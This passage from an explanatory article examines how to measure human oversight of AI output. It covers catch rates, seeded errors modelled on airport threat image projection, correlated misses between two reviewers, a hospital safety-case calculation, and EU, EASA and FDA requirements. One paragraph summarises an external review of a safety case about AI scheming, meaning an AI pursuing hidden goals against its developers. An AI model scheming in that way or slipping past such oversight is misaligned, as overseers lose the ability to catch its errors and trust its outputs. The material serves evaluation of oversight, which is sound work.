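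| The reviewer doesn't fail on the same cases as the AI | The reviewer's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong | The reviewer's accuracy on all cases |

The first three premises describe stages, and errors can get through at each one. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the AI's errors, act in time on 90% of those they notice, and correctly fix 90% of those they act on. The catch rate is 0.9³, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of the errors get through. If the three percentages come from separate tests, multiplying them may not give the true catch rate, because errors that are hard to notice may also take longest to fix. Following the same errors through all three stages is safer.

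The fourth premise determines which cases to measure the other three on. Overall accuracy can hide a failure here, as with the doctor in the first section who shared half of the AI's mistakes.

A reviewer's authority to stop the work is hard to test in a laboratory, where nobody loses anything by stopping. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, reviewers under organisational pressure can end up just confirming the AI's output. Its recommendations include a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, access to the original evidence, and measurable ways to override the AI or escalate a concern. An organisation can also examine past overrides. If managers reversed most of them to meet deadlines, the reviewers had little authority in practice.

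The premises don't have to hold in every case. The catch rate only has to be high enough given how often the AI errs and how much harm an error would do, provided the reviewers don't cause too much harm themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, counting the risks that human intervention introduces. An organisation therefore also needs to know the false override rate.

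### What a clean record shows

Suppose a team handles 3,000 independent cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would still have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 5% chance of such a record. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper limit. For *n* cases without a failure,

95% upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

This is often called the rule of three. At the 0.1% limit, a hospital that reads 200,000 scans a year could have 200 serious failures a year. One failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

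To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. It will probably fail at least once in that many cases unless it is much safer than the claim requires. If its true rate is just under 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failures in 30,000 cases is only about 5%. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose one reviewer in 20 approves everything without reading it. A test with ten reviewers has a 60% chance of including none of them, however many cases each reviewer checks, so it could produce a perfect record and still miss the main danger.

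Counting failures of the whole team is inefficient because most cases don't test the reviewer. If the AI errs in 1% of 10,000 cases, only about 100 cases show whether the reviewer catches errors. If the reviewer catches 80 of those 100, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 71% to 87%. Even after 10,000 cases, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 29%, a more than twofold range.

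The interval is wider still if the same people review many of the errors because, as with the doctors and scans in the previous section, one person's results are not independent. A common correction is

effective number of errors = actual number / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *k* is the number of errors each reviewer faces, and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers each face ten errors and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which makes *r* about 0.1. The 100 errors then provide as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to 67–89%. If two reviewers face 50 errors each, the effective number is only 17 and the interval is about 56–93%. This interval is probably still too narrow, because two reviewers are too few to estimate how much reviewers differ.

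### Seeded errors

An organisation can get more informative cases by seeding the AI's output with known errors. Without seeding, an AI with a 1% error rate would produce 1,000 errors in about 100,000 cases. If reviewers catch 800 of 1,000 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 77–82%, before any correction for clustering.

Airports have long used this method to test the security officers who screen baggage. With *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system tells them at once whether it was projected. If it was, they examine the bag again without the inserted picture. Airports typically project threats into the images of 1% to 4% of bags.

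In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones, using a measure called *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

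About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 threats per screener, depending on the half-year. The number was highest at the end of the study, when most screeners did so well that their scores differed little.

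The airport's screeners saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. Most reviewers of AI output would take much longer to see that many. If one in 50 outputs contains a seeded error, someone who checks 50 outputs a day would need 100 working days to see 100 seeded errors, and the developer might update the AI before then.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item. Projected threats can therefore help identify the screeners who need training.

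Scores on projected threats are less useful for estimating how many real threats get through. Screeners found 79% of the items smuggled in covert tests, which was lower than their score on projected threats, which had reached about 90% by the later years. If an airport relied on a score of 90% when the true catch rate was 79%, it would expect 10 misses per 100 threats instead of 21. The 79% is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports 1,184 covert tests in one place, but its categories add up to 1,483.

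Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport's system. About one image in six looked artificial. Screeners found a threat more easily if it lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray, but not if it seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe.

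Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the misaligned images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. If the airport in the first study was similar, unrealistic images explain only a small part of its gap between projected and smuggled threats. The smuggled items may have been harder to find because people chose where to hide them, while the software placed its threats at random.

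Another objection is that seeding makes reviewers more alert. Airports want this, but the measured catch rate may apply only while the seeding continues, because of the low prevalence effect described earlier. If an AI errs in 0.1% of cases and an organisation seeds errors into another 2%, its reviewers see errors 21 times as often as they would without seeding.

The feedback can also mislead screeners who only ever see projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that these screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no projected threat, and recommend keeping covert tests for this reason. The airport's system also couldn't measure false alarms, because it recorded only hits and misses for projected threats. For AI output, evaluators can estimate the false override rate by including outputs they know to be correct.

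Realistic errors may be harder to seed in a language model's output than in an X-ray machine's images. If someone changes a drug dose in an AI's report by hand, the new dose may contradict the rest of the report, whereas the AI's own mistakes often fit its reasoning. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reusing mistakes the AI has really made, but this leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed. They also need a reliable way to remove seeded errors before anyone acts on them.

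### A second reviewer

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an obvious remedy is to add a second, as aviation often does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cites two pilots on the flight deck, air traffic controllers working in pairs, and maintenance sign-offs as examples.

A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

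share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will. The second reviewer then still catches 80% of all errors, but only 40% of those the first one missed.

This can happen even when the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose one third of the AI's errors are subtle, each reviewer independently misses 60% of those, and nobody misses the rest. Each reviewer alone misses 20% of all errors, and two together miss ⅓ × 0.6² = 12%. A third reviewer would lower this to 7.2%. It would take five to get below 4%, the rate two reviewers would achieve if their misses were independent across all errors.

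Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that someone else will check. If this raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, and the correlation stayed at 0.5, 19.5% of errors would get past both reviewers, almost as many as the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

To measure the correlation, evaluators can give both reviewers the same seeded errors without letting them confer, then count the errors that both miss. If both miss about 4 of 100 errors, that would suggest independence, while about 12 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. Giving the second reviewer different information, such as the original X-ray without the AI's report, may lower the correlation. A second AI is a doubtful substitute for the second reviewer because, as described earlier, language models often make the same mistakes.

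### From test results to a safety case

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence to support a specific claim about a specific use, because no single test can show that a team is safe. Suppose a hospital claims that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its AI-assisted reports will contain an uncaught error. It could support this claim with two tests and the supervision model described earlier. For simplicity, the example leaves out false overrides.

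First, the hospital runs the AI alone on 10,000 old cases and finds 100 errors. The interval for the error rate is 0.8% to 1.2%. Then it seeds 1,000 errors, of which reviewers catch 800. The interval for the share they miss is about 18% to 23%. Taking the worse end of both intervals, the model gives

uncaught errors = 1.2% × 23% = 0.28%

This is just below the claimed limit of 0.3%, but the calculation assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. Based on the airport figures, they may miss real errors twice as often, in which case the result is 0.55% and the claim fails. Larger tests wouldn't solve this problem. Even if the hospital knew that the AI's error rate was exactly 1% and that reviewers missed exactly 20% of seeded errors, doubling the misses would give 0.4%, which is still above the limit. The hospital would do better to spend its money on more realistic seeded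 errors.

Monitoring the system in use can test the assumption. Suppose experts re-examine 3,000 randomly chosen reports that reviewers have approved. If the uncaught error rate is at the claimed limit of 0.3%, they should find about nine errors. The hospital could decide in advance to suspend the system if they find 15 or more. The chance of suspension would be about 4% if the true rate is 0.3%, and about 68% if it is 0.55%. A dangerous system with the higher rate would therefore pass about a third of the time, and more often if the experts overlook the same errors as the reviewers.

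This kind of rule fits the recommendation in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* to base decisions to halt or withdraw a system on concrete failure thresholds. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because an organisation that already depends on the AI will be tempted to explain away 15 errors. The paper also recommends naming someone responsible for the safety of the whole system in use.

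Monitoring also has to detect changes that make the original tests outdated. The National Academies report recommends recording incidents, software updates and changes in working conditions. It cites an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The report also found little guidance on testing human-AI teams at the limits of the AI's abilities, where evidence is most important to a safety case.

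Outsiders may find gaps that a safety case's own writers miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. DeepMind had already identified several weaknesses in relying on human oversight. The reviewers added that it had not specified what the oversight would consist of in practice. They also questioned its comparison between AI systems and human employees, because AI systems act faster, may produce more than people can review, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

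The last point affects the hospital's calculation because a software fault could cause 100 similar errors in one afternoon. The yearly error rate might hardly change, but the reviewers might not have time to deal with all the errors. A safety case should therefore state how many outputs each reviewer handles, what information they see and what happens when they fall behind.

The same review argues that tests alone can't justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. It says the developer must also show that its processes and organisation are sound, as companies in aviation and nuclear power do. This argument is persuasive for human-AI teams, because a manager who halves the time for each human review can invalidate the measured catch rate without changing the AI.

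### What authorities ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

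EASA is developing more detailed guidance for aviation. Its March 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue of the paper that adds advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent (EASA (2026)). It had also proposed specifications in November 2025 in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14.

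The main US document for medical devices is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if users do them incorrectly or not at all. It then recommends watching representative users attempt these tasks under realistic conditions.

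The three authorities address the premises of the human-check argument in different ways:

| Premise | EU AI Act | EASA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the error | Reviewers can detect anomalies and know about the tendency to over-rely on AI | Explanations let users judge whether an output is appropriate | Testers observe users doing critical tasks |
| Has time | Reviewers can interrupt the system | The timing of explanations suits the urgency of the situation | Test conditions are realistic |
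| Has skill and authority | Reviewers have the necessary competence, training and authority | Users have a clear role, training and a means of override | Test participants resemble real users and get similar training |
| Fails on different cases | Two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications | Cross-checking is at least as effective as with two people | No specific requirement |

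Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies neither a minimum catch rate nor a way to measure it. Reviewers could have clear explanations, good training and a stop button and still miss half of a system's errors. Leaving a single number out of the law is reasonable because the law covers uses as different as marking exams and controlling borders, but technical standards could set numbers for particular uses. Without such standards, a provider and a regulator have no agreed way to settle a dispute over whether oversight is "effective".

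The Act's two-person rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera images, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It requires separate checks but doesn't require measuring whether the two people make the same mistakes. An AI that searches many faces for the best match will probably make most of its errors on people who look alike, who are also hard for human checkers to tell apart. The share of errors that both checkers miss could therefore be closer to the 12% in the earlier example than to the 4%.

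*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) is more explicit that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA's concept paper names over-reliance as a likely source of error and says that if an AI replaces one of two people, the new procedure should be at least as effective as the old one. This benchmark is useful, but applying it requires knowing how many errors two people catch between them, and the concept paper's guidance on errors gives no figure or method for this.

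EASA also says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This makes sense if the verification is complete and independent. But if an organisation assumes so without testing it, a tool could skip the qualification that would have revealed its errors, and a weak human check could miss them. Testing the verifiers with seeded errors would reduce this risk.

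The FDA's guidance comes closest to measuring what people do, because it recommends that manufacturers test at least 15 people from each distinct group of real users. If a problem affects 20% of users, a test with 15 people has a 96% chance of revealing it. If it affects 1% of users, the chance is only 14%. The test is designed to find faults in a device's interface, and it does not estimate a catch rate. Even if all 15 participants notice a wrong AI output, the share of users who would miss it could be as high as 18%, at the 95% upper confidence limit.
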